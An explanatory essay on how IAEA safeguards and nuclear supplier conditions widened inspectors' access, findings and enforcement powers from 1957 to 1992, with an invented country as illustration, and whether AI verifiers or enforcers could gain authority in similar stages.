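# How international verification bodies gained authority step by step, and whether AI enforcers could follow the same path

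## What verification authority is and what it means to widen it

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether actors comply with the rules or obligations they agreed to. States do this by exchanging declarations, measuring materials, sending inspectors onto one another's territory, and watching from a distance with satellites and other sensors. Some agreements leave the checking to the parties, while others give it to an international body with its own staff. The best known of these bodies is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

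The IAEA grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea recount in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). Its founding treaty, the Statute, dates from 23 October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Statute required the Agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its own help served no military purpose. The legal and technical measures for checking this are called safeguards. They became much more important after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. The NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons to acquire them and requires those members to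 accept IAEA safeguards.

An inspectorate's authority can mean at least three powers. Access authority is the right to obtain information and enter places. Authority to make findings is the right to state officially whether a party complies. Enforcement authority is the right to impose consequences on a party that does not comply. These powers need not come together, so saying that an inspectorate's authority "grew" is vague unless one specifies which power grew.

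Norland, an invented country, has one research reactor and one store for spent fuel. Norland's agreement lets an inspector from an international agency into the reactor hall and the store. She counts the fuel assemblies, compares her count with the operator's records, checks that the seals from the last visit are intact, and takes a sample for the laboratory. Two assemblies that appear in the records are missing from the store. Across the yard is a workshop with a new ventilation stack, but the agreement does not mention the workshop and she may not enter it. She records the shortfall, and her agency passes the numbers to Norland's treaty partners, who are free to draw their own conclusions.

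Suppose Norland now agrees to open the workshop, and nothing else changes. The inspector can swab the surfaces inside for traces of plutonium, which makes her report more informative. But the agency still only passes on measurements, and Norland's partners still have to devise any penalty themselves.

Or suppose the workshop stays shut but the agency gains the right to publish a conclusion. It may declare Norland in breach, or make a weaker statement, such as that it cannot confirm that the missing fuel remains in peaceful use. The inspector has seen nothing new, but Norland's partners can no longer privately decide that the two missing assemblies are a bookkeeping error, and a government that would rather keep quiet about an ally will find it harder to do so.

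Enforcement authority can also widen on its own. The inspector still enters the same two buildings and the agency still issues no verdicts, but a shortfall above a fixed amount now entitles the agency to halt Norland's fuel deliveries until the operator accounts for the difference. A penalty seems to require a judgement, and here the negotiators made that judgement in advance by writing the threshold into the treaty.

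### How the IAEA divides the powers

At the IAEA different people hold each of these powers, and the Statute already separates them.

The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors, who belong to the Agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, "access at all times to all places and data" and to any person whose job involves safeguarded material, but only as needed to account for the material and check compliance with the agreement. The Agency must consult the state before it designates inspectors, and the state may send escorts, provided they do not slow the inspectors down. Most NPT members have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and sets out the inspections in more detail. Carlson and colleagues list three kinds. Ad hoc inspections check, for instance, a state's initial report of what it has. Routine inspections are limited to agreed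 strategic points in a facility. Special inspections are used when the information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough, and they can reach places the state never declared, after consultation with it.

Besides counting, the Secretariat compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as open sources and tips from other governments, as Krawec describes. When something does not fit, the Agency can ask the state to explain before taking the concern further, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. The staff may not take instructions from any government, but their head, the Director General, answers to the Board of Governors, whose members are governments.

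The IAEA's Board of Governors makes findings of non-compliance. It has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates some of them (13, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024)) for their standing in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all IAEA members, elects the rest. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, except on budget matters.

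Article XII.C of the Statute sets out the procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and reports the non-compliance to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The article also makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", so on paper both the inspectors and the Board judge compliance, but only the Board's judgement triggers the later steps. Because the text uses "shall" at each step, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the process automatic in theory.

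The words "which it finds" matter a good deal in practice. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that non-compliance has no accepted definition, and takes it to mean a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement. By his count, the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–2008 had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered those breaches very serious but did not make a finding of non-compliance. Carlson attributes both failures to causes such as poor training and weak national regulators, and he may well be right. Inspectors had established that the two states failed to declare what they should have, but governments decided separately whether that amounted to non-compliance.

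The standard of proof matters as much as the vote. Inspectors are not expected to find a finished bomb, so comprehensive agreements let the Board act when the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Diversion means using nuclear material for a forbidden purpose. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and then "may" report. Carlson argues that the word "may" was included to let the Board act on strong suspicion, and that it does not permit the Board to find a breach and leave it unreported. His main evidence is a history of the negotiations that American participants compiled and experts from other states reviewed, which is good evidence but weaker than an official record.

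The Statute has also given the Board modest sanctions since 1957. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may order a cut or a halt to assistance from the Agency or a member state, and it may call for the return of materials and equipment. Article XII.C also lets the Agency suspend a member's rights and privileges, but under Article XIX the Board can only recommend suspension. The General Conference decides by a two-thirds majority, and it may suspend only a member that has persistently violated its obligations. The Statute's drafters were thinking of a "recipient State" that depended on nuclear help from abroad. The Board can take back little from a state that built its own reactors and mines its own uranium.

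Any heavier penalty has to come from the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members and can authorise military force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a measure. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance, sanctions looked unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the IAEA's counterpart for chemical weapons, also depends on the Council. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, while tougher measures stalled in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. Wasil also writes that the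 IAEA itself does not punish states. That is slightly too strong, because the Agency's Statute provides for some sanctions, but it is close to true for a state that does not depend on Agency assistance.

### Why widening needs consent, a new reading or force

Joining the IAEA does not by itself subject a state to any of these powers. The Statute lets the Agency apply safeguards to things it has supplied, or where a state or the parties to an arrangement ask for them. Carlson reports that lawyers describe these provisions as "non-self-executing", meaning that they have legal effect only once a particular agreement between the Agency and a state incorporates them. A state's obligations to inspectors therefore depend on its own agreement and may differ from those of other states.

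Members can amend the Statute itself. An amendment comes into force for all members, including those that voted against it, once two-thirds of the General Conference has approved it and two-thirds of the members have ratified it. Any member unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw. An amendment that promised inspectors more access would presumably have no practical effect until individual agreements were updated to match. An amendment on sanctions might have an effect sooner, if Carlson is right that the Agency's rights under Article XII.C do not depend on those agreements.

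That leaves three practical routes to wider authority, and the IAEA used all of them in the 1990s. The first is new consent, where a state signs a further agreement. The main example is the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives the Agency more information and access to more places. The second is reinterpretation, where the Agency and its member states conclude that an existing text allows more than anyone had been doing under it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that trains people in safeguards, notes that the Agency could introduce some of its new measures under the existing system, while others required the new legal instrument. The third is compulsion. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give inspectors unrestricted access to its nuclear facilities, which no state had accepted in an ordinary safeguards agreement.

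The routes differ in which states they cover. A new agreement covers only the states that sign it, and the states that worry inspectors most are probably the least willing to sign. Reinterpreting an existing agreement covers every state that signed it, immediately and without new ratification, but the wording has to support the new reading, and a government can object that it agreed to something narrower. Compulsion can give inspectors more extensive powers than either, but it requires a state too weak to refuse and a coalition willing to insist, which rarely occur together.

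The line between consent and compulsion is also blurry. If a supplier will sell a reactor only to a country that accepts wider inspections, the country's agreement is voluntary in law but less so in practice. It still counts as consent here because the country can give up the sale, whereas a defeated state facing a Security Council resolution has no such option.

### AI as the inspector and AI as the thing inspected

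Some people now propose that AI systems take on wider roles in verifying and enforcing agreements in stages, earning each role through good performance in the one before, as international inspectorates are said to have done. An AI verifier would gather or judge evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. An AI enforcer would also decide on or carry out the consequences of a breach. The historical comparison supports widening an AI system's power only if inspectorates gained the same kind of power. A record of inspectors entering more buildings would support letting an AI verifier see more data, but it would be much weaker support for letting an AI system impose penalties. The IAEA's sanctions clause has not changed since 1957. We therefore need to know which of the three powers grew in the historical cases, what made it grow, and whether the same causes could work for an AI system.

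The better-known "IAEA for AI" is a different idea, because there AI development is what gets inspected. OpenAI's cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023 (Klein and Patrick, 2024), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed a similar agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for the most advanced systems. Wasil notes that other versions would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA verification tools, without taking a side on whether such an agency should exist. For example, the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit could become a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data centre. She rates this as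 hard to achieve for now because it requires a central body with the power to demand the inventory.

The three powers also help in judging these schemes. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a near-universal AI agency could give most states consultation rights and complaint procedures, while the few that already own the computing power kept real inspection and the power to define compliance. Most states would then belong to the agency without access authority or any say in findings.

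Arguments about creating an agency to inspect AI developers often do not apply to using AI systems as inspectors, and vice versa. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that nuclear and AI technology are very different. If they are right, that counts against copying the IAEA to inspect AI developers, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could competently judge evidence from a uranium plant. Similarly, doubts about whether an AI system's judgements deserve trust do not apply to an AI agency staffed entirely by human inspectors. The two ideas overlap only where AI systems would inspect AI developers, which raises the further problem that the inspector might be the product of a company under inspection.

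## From one reactor to whole countries: IAEA safeguards, 1957–1971

The first nuclear inspectors worked for exporting countries. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" on atomic energy, but countries at the UN talks that began in 1946 could not agree on an international body to run them. Exporters of reactors and nuclear material therefore made their own arrangements with each buyer, as Carlson and colleagues describe. The buyer declared that it would use the goods only for peaceful purposes, and some sellers sent officials to check. In time these officials also audited the buyer's accounts, measured the material and took samples home for analysis. The IAEA inherited most of these methods.

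Whether the IAEA would take over inspections was disputed. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply reactors to EURATOM, the nuclear community of six Western European states, and to let EURATOM do its own inspecting. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes how Sterling Cole, the Agency's first Director General, protested to President Eisenhower, while the US member of the Board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a stable Western Europe. EURATOM also had a working safeguards system, which the IAEA did not. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support IAEA safeguards, because they would not cover West Germany, the country it distrusted most. The Soviet Union then sided with the critics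 of safeguards, above all India.

In June 1958 India asked the Board to put off creating a safeguards division. Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies supported the motion, which lost by 17 votes to 6. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of foreign officials inspecting their most advanced research and industry, and feared disruption and espionage. Their objections were stronger because the countries with nuclear weapons, the EURATOM members and the Soviet Union's allies would all escape inspection. India probably also resented having to open its plants while richer countries kept theirs closed.

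### One reactor, then small reactors

Canada and Japan broke the deadlock with a single research reactor. Japan's JRR-3 needed natural uranium, which Canada in effect donated through the IAEA. Both governments wanted to use the transfer to put the Statute's safeguards clauses into practice. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved ad hoc safeguards for JRR-3 by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. According to Carlson and colleagues, the procedures specified the reports and inspections required until the reactor reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The IAEA's first safeguards therefore covered one reactor and its fuel, for a limited time, in a country that had asked for them.

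The Board could not spend several days on every small transfer, so it began work on general rules. Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, chaired the experts who drafted them. After a heated debate, the General Conference voted 43 to 19 to take note of the draft, and the Board approved it on 31 January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition. The IAEA published the rules as information circular INFCIRC/26. They covered reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which in practice meant mostly research reactors. Like the Statute's safeguards clauses, they bound a state only once it had signed an agreement.

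In June 1961 the Board added rules for inspectors that removed much of the access "at all times" provided for in the Statute. The IAEA now had to give at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, including the inspector's name, the time and place of arrival, and the items to be inspected. Each inspector needed the host government's approval, which the government could withdraw at any time. It could also decide where inspectors entered the country and which routes they followed. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, checking the design of a very low-power research reactor in Norway.

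### The Soviet Union changes sides

In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, that the rules should cover reactors of any size. India did not object this time. Fischer suggests this was because Canada and the United States were selling India power reactors, and the extension would let the IAEA safeguard them. In June the Soviet Union also voted for the revised text. Its ambassador, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his country had always considered safeguards the Agency's most important task.

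Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had taken part in the negotiations on the Statute, attributed the reversal mainly to the thaw between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer accepts that the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which it had earlier helped towards a bomb, may also have contributed, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's emerging nuclear programme. That fear is a plausible motive, but it does not explain the timing very well. The Soviet Union already distrusted West Germany in 1958, when it opposed safeguards, and in 1963 IAEA inspectors still had no access to West German plants. The thaw and the quarrel with China better explain why the change came when it did. The IAEA's own performance can hardly have persuaded Moscow, because its inspectors had been at work for only about a year.

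Once both superpowers supported safeguards, the rules expanded quickly. Fischer quotes a description of INFCIRC/26 as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". A working group, again under Randers, replaced it within a year with a clearer text, INFCIRC/66, which the Board and the General Conference approved unanimously in September 1965. In 1966 the Board added reprocessing plants, which matter far more for weapons than research reactors do because they dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. In 1968 it added the plants that convert nuclear material and make it into fuel. Plants that enrich uranium still had no detailed procedures.

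INFCIRC/66 tied the number of inspections to the amount of dangerous material. The text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, measures nuclear material in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so 1,000 kg enriched to 20% counts as 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 effective kilograms. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram received no routine inspections, one with 40 could receive at most eight a year, and above 60 the Agency had a right of access at all times. A large power reactor with 80 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3% would exceed that threshold, with 72 effective kilograms.

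Safeguards also followed the material. If a country irradiated safeguarded fuel, the plutonium created in it came under safeguards too, and so did a home-built plant while it processed that plutonium. As countries learned to build their own facilities, inspectors could therefore follow imported material into places that no exporter had supplied. But a country could lawfully keep a plant outside the system if it used only domestic uranium and equipment.

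The United States then began replacing its own inspectors with the IAEA's. It would insist on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended nuclear supply agreement except those with EURATOM, and Britain followed. Japan had proposed such a transfer as early as 1958, and in September 1963 it placed all its American-supplied plants and fuel under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. America's other partners all objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. But many of their agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American supplies, so they gave in. Suppliers would use this kind of leverage much more ambitiously after 1974.

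By June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later its Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors, two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel-cycle plants.

### All the nuclear material in a country

Mexico was the first country outside EURATOM to place its whole nuclear programme under safeguards. After the Cuban missile crisis, it had led the effort to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco, which 21 countries negotiated and opened for signature in February 1967, requires each party to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Mexico's agreement entered into force on 6 September 1968. It needed no new type of document because INFCIRC/66 already allowed a state to submit any of its activities to safeguards, and Mexico submitted all of its current and future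 ones.

The NPT turned Mexico's choice into a general obligation. Ireland had raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on it in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union presented separate draft treaties in 1965 and identical ones in August 1967, but left Article III, on safeguards, blank. West Germany was still the main concern for the Soviet side. In 1966, Poland and Czechoslovakia had offered to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities if West Germany would do the same. The superpowers eventually agreed on a text for Article III, and the General Assembly adopted the finished treaty in June 1968.

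Article III.1 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The first parties had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty taking effect and bring them into force within 18 months of starting talks. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept safeguards. They later volunteered some facilities but could withdraw them.

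This was by far the largest step of the period, but it also narrowed safeguards in two ways. INFCIRC/66 agreements prohibited using safeguarded items for any military purpose. The NPT forbids only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so a country may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. The new safeguards also applied only to nuclear material, whereas INFCIRC/66 also covered reactors and other equipment.

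The demand for inspections under the NPT came from governments that wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, above all from two superpowers that would not have to submit to the inspections themselves. The IAEA's record probably helped by making the larger task look feasible. Carlson and colleagues write that the 1960s built confidence among member states, some of which had doubted that safeguards could work at all. The rules were also open to revision. INFCIRC/26 called for a review after two years' experience, as did the later additions on reprocessing and fuel plants. But in 1968 that experience was thin. The IAEA had inspected a reprocessing plant only once, in a 1967 trial in the United States, and it did not hold a training course for its inspectors until 1969.

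### What the industrial states got in return

The IAEA now needed a new model agreement, and in April 1970 the Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to all member states, to draft one. Forty-eight states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, chaired most of the meetings. His appointment had worried some NATO governments, but Fischer judged that he did the job outstandingly well. The Board approved the model agreement, INFCIRC/153. Only France dissented, over how to share the costs.

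The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted wide access for inspectors. West Germany, its EURATOM partners and Japan wanted tighter limits, because they would have to open their advanced nuclear industries to foreign officials while their American and British competitors were not obliged to. West Germany's research centre at Karlsruhe developed a technical alternative, in which instruments would track the flow of material through a plant and do some of the inspectors' work. The NPT's preamble already endorsed safeguarding that flow at "certain strategic points", and the EURATOM delegations made these points the limit of routine access.

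A strategic point is a place that the state and the IAEA agree on in advance, where inspectors can measure material, check a seal or service a camera. In a plant that makes reactor fuel, the points might be the door where uranium powder arrives, the store, and the bay from which finished fuel leaves. Inspectors could then work out how much uranium should be inside without walking through the hall that contains the company's own process and machinery. The agreed points had to be enough for the Agency to do its job, and routine inspectors had no right to go beyond them. Ad hoc and special inspections were not limited to these points, but a special inspection required either the state's agreement or a Board decision that the matter was urgent and essential.

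Under the new system, each state would keep its own accounts of nuclear material. Japan first proposed that the IAEA check only how each state carried out its controls. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also make "independent measurements and observations", and Japan and the EURATOM states accepted this. In return, the Agency must take account of how well each national system works and avoid duplicating its work.

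Other clauses protected industry more directly. The Agency may demand only the information it needs, must guard commercial secrets, and must be prepared to study especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. Uranium exporters won an exemption from inspection for mines and concentrate, though states must still report exports and imports. Poorer countries won a limit on their share of the costs. INFCIRC/153 thus let the IAEA inspect many more places but, as Fischer observes, gave it less freedom inside each than INFCIRC/66 had.

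The EURATOM states and Japan gained further leverage by refusing to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly which inspections they would face. EURATOM's negotiators proposed that EURATOM itself apply the safeguards, with the IAEA making only spot checks. The IAEA refused, and the two bodies settled on parallel inspections in which EURATOM's staff would spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's. Japan won similar terms, on condition that it build a national system as effective and independent as EURATOM's. IAEA negotiators claimed purely technical reasons for these arrangements, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction" because the arrangements were made to secure ratification. Both agreements came into force only in 1977.

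### Counting plutonium

INFCIRC/153 directs inspectors to aim for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. It gives no numbers, and an advisory group that the Director General set up in 1975 later guided the choice of figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. "Timely" depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

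The main method is material accountancy, which works much like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator divides its plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically counts what is inside. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. They then calculate the unaccounted-for material:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

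A hypothetical plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 48 kg. The unaccounted-for material is 50 + 1,000 − 990 − 48 = 12 kg, enough for a bomb. But plutonium in a processing plant sits in solutions, powders and pipes, and nobody can weigh it exactly. If the measurement error on the year's balance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg, or 1% of the plutonium handled, the plant would show a gap of 12 kg or more about one year in nine even if nobody had diverted any plutonium.

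Inspectors therefore need a threshold. If they want to accuse an honest plant no more than 5% of the time, they should raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, here about 16.5 kg. To have a 95% chance of crossing that threshold, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

Smallest reliably detectable loss ≈ 3.3 × 10 kg = 33 kg

That is about four significant quantities. If someone removed 8 kg over the year, the alarm would sound only about 20% of the time. To catch 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to cut its error from 1% to about 0.24%, or keep the 1% error and handle no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

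More frequent stocktaking helps against a sudden theft, because less plutonium passes through in a month, so the measurement error is smaller. It helps less against slow removal. Eight kilograms spread over a year is only 0.67 kg a month, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every month, so adding up the monthly results does not remove it. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson write that one trick inspectors had to anticipate was an operator hiding a diversion inside the normal unaccounted-for material.

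The 1967 trial had looked encouraging. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through the reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, and less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for, which would be under 3 kg on 1,000 kg. But one good result could not show how much results would vary over many years. Carlson and colleagues report that states and the IAEA later had to devise special guidelines for large reprocessing plants, because accountancy alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. INFCIRC/153 had already provided some support for accountancy by making seals and cameras "important complementary measures".

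These numbers also shaped what inspectors could officially conclude. INFCIRC/153 defines the technical conclusion of their work as a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant and how accurate that figure is. It widened the authority to make findings in one respect, by introducing the standard of proof that lets the Board act without evidence of a bomb. Its aim therefore includes detecting diversion "for purposes unknown". It did not widen enforcement authority, because, like INFCIRC/66, it simply refers back to the Statute's sanctions.

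A more basic limit of accountancy is that it starts from what the state declares. INFCIRC/153 gave the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards applied to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, including any that the country had failed to declare. Yet Bytchkov and Carlson show that inspectors kept working facility by facility, much as they had under INFCIRC/66, and write that nobody fully appreciated at the time what the wider scope would require. The IAEA assumed that a bomb programme would probably draw on declared plants and so cause discrepancies in their accounts. It recognised that a state might build a separate programme, but believed that its inspectors had no means of detecting one. Carlson and colleagues quote a statement from the period that called the idea of inspectors roaming a country in search of secret plants "universally unacceptable". Governments were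 expected to find such plants with their own intelligence and tell the Agency, but this arrangement failed in Iraq.

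## Supplying nuclear technology only to states that accept wider safeguards

India, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and several other countries with nuclear programmes stayed out of the NPT in the 1970s, so inspectors there could check only the items listed in a safeguards agreement. Their governments still wanted foreign reactors, fuel and equipment, and exporters gradually made wider inspection a condition of supply. This didn't require amending the IAEA's Statute or the NPT, because buyers could sign a type of agreement that already existed.

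### India's test and the exporters' response

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under lax safeguards and that ran on American heavy water. Canada had agreed to provide the reactor as aid in 1956, before the IAEA existed. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes but accepted no international inspectors, and later argued that a peaceful explosion kept the promise. Running steadily at its heat output of 40 megawatts, CIRUS could make roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. According to an official post-mortem described by the Wilson Center, American intelligence missed the preparations partly because policymakers had given India's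 programme a low priority.

Exporting countries in the NPT were already working on common rules. Article III.2 forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The article does not list the equipment, so a seller could win business by reading it loosely. In 1971 a group of exporters began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to agree on a list. The Zangger Committee published it in September 1974 and called it the trigger list, because selling anything on it triggered a demand for safeguards. Those safeguards had to cover only the material the buyer used or produced in the supplied item.

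France had not joined the NPT, took no part in the Committee, and was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. The United States therefore proposed a separate forum, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in 1975. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was worried about proliferation, but the Wilson Center reports that he also wanted to keep American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", presumably by imposing rules that other exporters ignored. France's participation made the Group possible but limited its guidelines to what every member would accept, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France and West Germany would not make comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale.

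The guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, still went beyond the trigger list. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, so it could no longer argue, as India had, that peaceful explosions were allowed. If the buyer copied an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant that it had imported, the copy came under safeguards too. Each government tells the IAEA that it will follow the guidelines, which are not a treaty, and applies them through its own export licences. No one can penalise a member that breaks them. The Group works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

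The US Congress then went further alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made comprehensive safeguards a condition for exporting reactors and fuel to countries that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. After about two years the condition also applied to existing contracts. This affected India's Tarapur power station, which ran on American enriched uranium, because India refused to open its other plants to inspectors. President Jimmy Carter still approved two fuel shipments in 1980. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had voted unanimously against them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States arranged for France to supply the fuel instead. Tarapur kept running under its old safeguards, and the Act had not opened any other Indian plant to inspection.

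### What a buyer gains and gives up

Suppose Norland, the invented country with the closed workshop, is outside the NPT and wants a power reactor that would leave it $3 billion better off. In return, it must open every nuclear site, including the workshop. It would have to pay for accountants, expose some industrial secrets, and give up the option of making bomb material unobserved. Suppose Norland puts the total cost at $1 billion. If every exporter insists on the condition, Norland should accept, because it still comes out $2 billion ahead.

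Now one capable exporter offers a similar reactor without the condition, for $500 million more. Norland gains $2.5 billion from that offer and keeps the workshop shut, so it buys there. In general, a buyer accepts only if

Cost of wider inspection < value of the conditional offer − value of the best alternative

The rival offer lowers the right-hand side from $3 billion to $0.5 billion, which is less than the $1 billion that inspection costs Norland. The rival also wins a sale at a higher price, so every exporter has a motive to defect and reason to suspect that the others will.

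A domestic industry reduces an exporter's leverage just as a rival exporter does. If Norland could build its own reactor and gain $2.2 billion from it, the conditional offer would be worth only $0.8 billion more, and Norland would again refuse. That leverage also shrinks after delivery, when the buyer needs only fuel and spare parts. A reactor that burns natural uranium, as CIRUS did, does not need foreign enrichment.

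Buyers also differ in how much they would lose by accepting inspection. A government that is planning a bomb might value secrecy at $10 billion, in which case no reactor on offer would persuade it to let inspectors in. Refusing to sell may still slow such a government down, but it won't get inspectors into the country. Supply conditions therefore work best on countries that have fairly little to hide.

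### Argentina: supply pressure and political change

Argentina accepted comprehensive safeguards after more than a decade of pressure. In 1979 it wanted a third power reactor, Atucha II, and a plant to make heavy water. Canada, which had begun requiring comprehensive safeguards after India's test, offered the reactor at a lower price, but Argentina bought the reactor from West Germany and the heavy-water plant from a Swiss company. Both sales came with safeguards only on what the seller supplied. The United States meanwhile stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentine research reactors. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Argentine officials blamed the American cut-off, though the military government may well have wanted the plant anyway. At this point, pressure from suppliers had not widened inspections and had possibly encouraged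 Argentina to build a new uninspected plant.

Relations with Brazil, Argentina's nuclear rival, changed more. The two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilians took power in Argentina in December 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and their presidents then invited each other to visit their enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December they signed an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in both countries. The agreement took effect in 1994, and Argentina joined the NPT a year later.

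Pressure from suppliers can hardly have started the rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil, which began while West Germany and Switzerland were still selling without requiring comprehensive safeguards, but it may have influenced the outcome. In 1990 West Germany, which was still supplying Atucha II, announced that it would require comprehensive safeguards for new contracts and, after a transition, for existing ones. President Carlos Menem's government also wanted foreign investment and better relations with Washington. Mutual inspection might have been enough to reassure Brazil, but exporters wanted the IAEA involved. Most likely, political change made inspection much easier for Argentina to accept, and exporters then had enough leverage to secure a role for the IAEA. It seems doubtful that the same leverage would have worked without the political change.

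### The 1992 rule and the exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. By then inspectors had begun to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had relied on foreign equipment. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members made comprehensive safeguards a condition for new exports of trigger-list items to any country other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. They exempted existing contracts and any supplies that a safeguarded plant urgently needed for safety.

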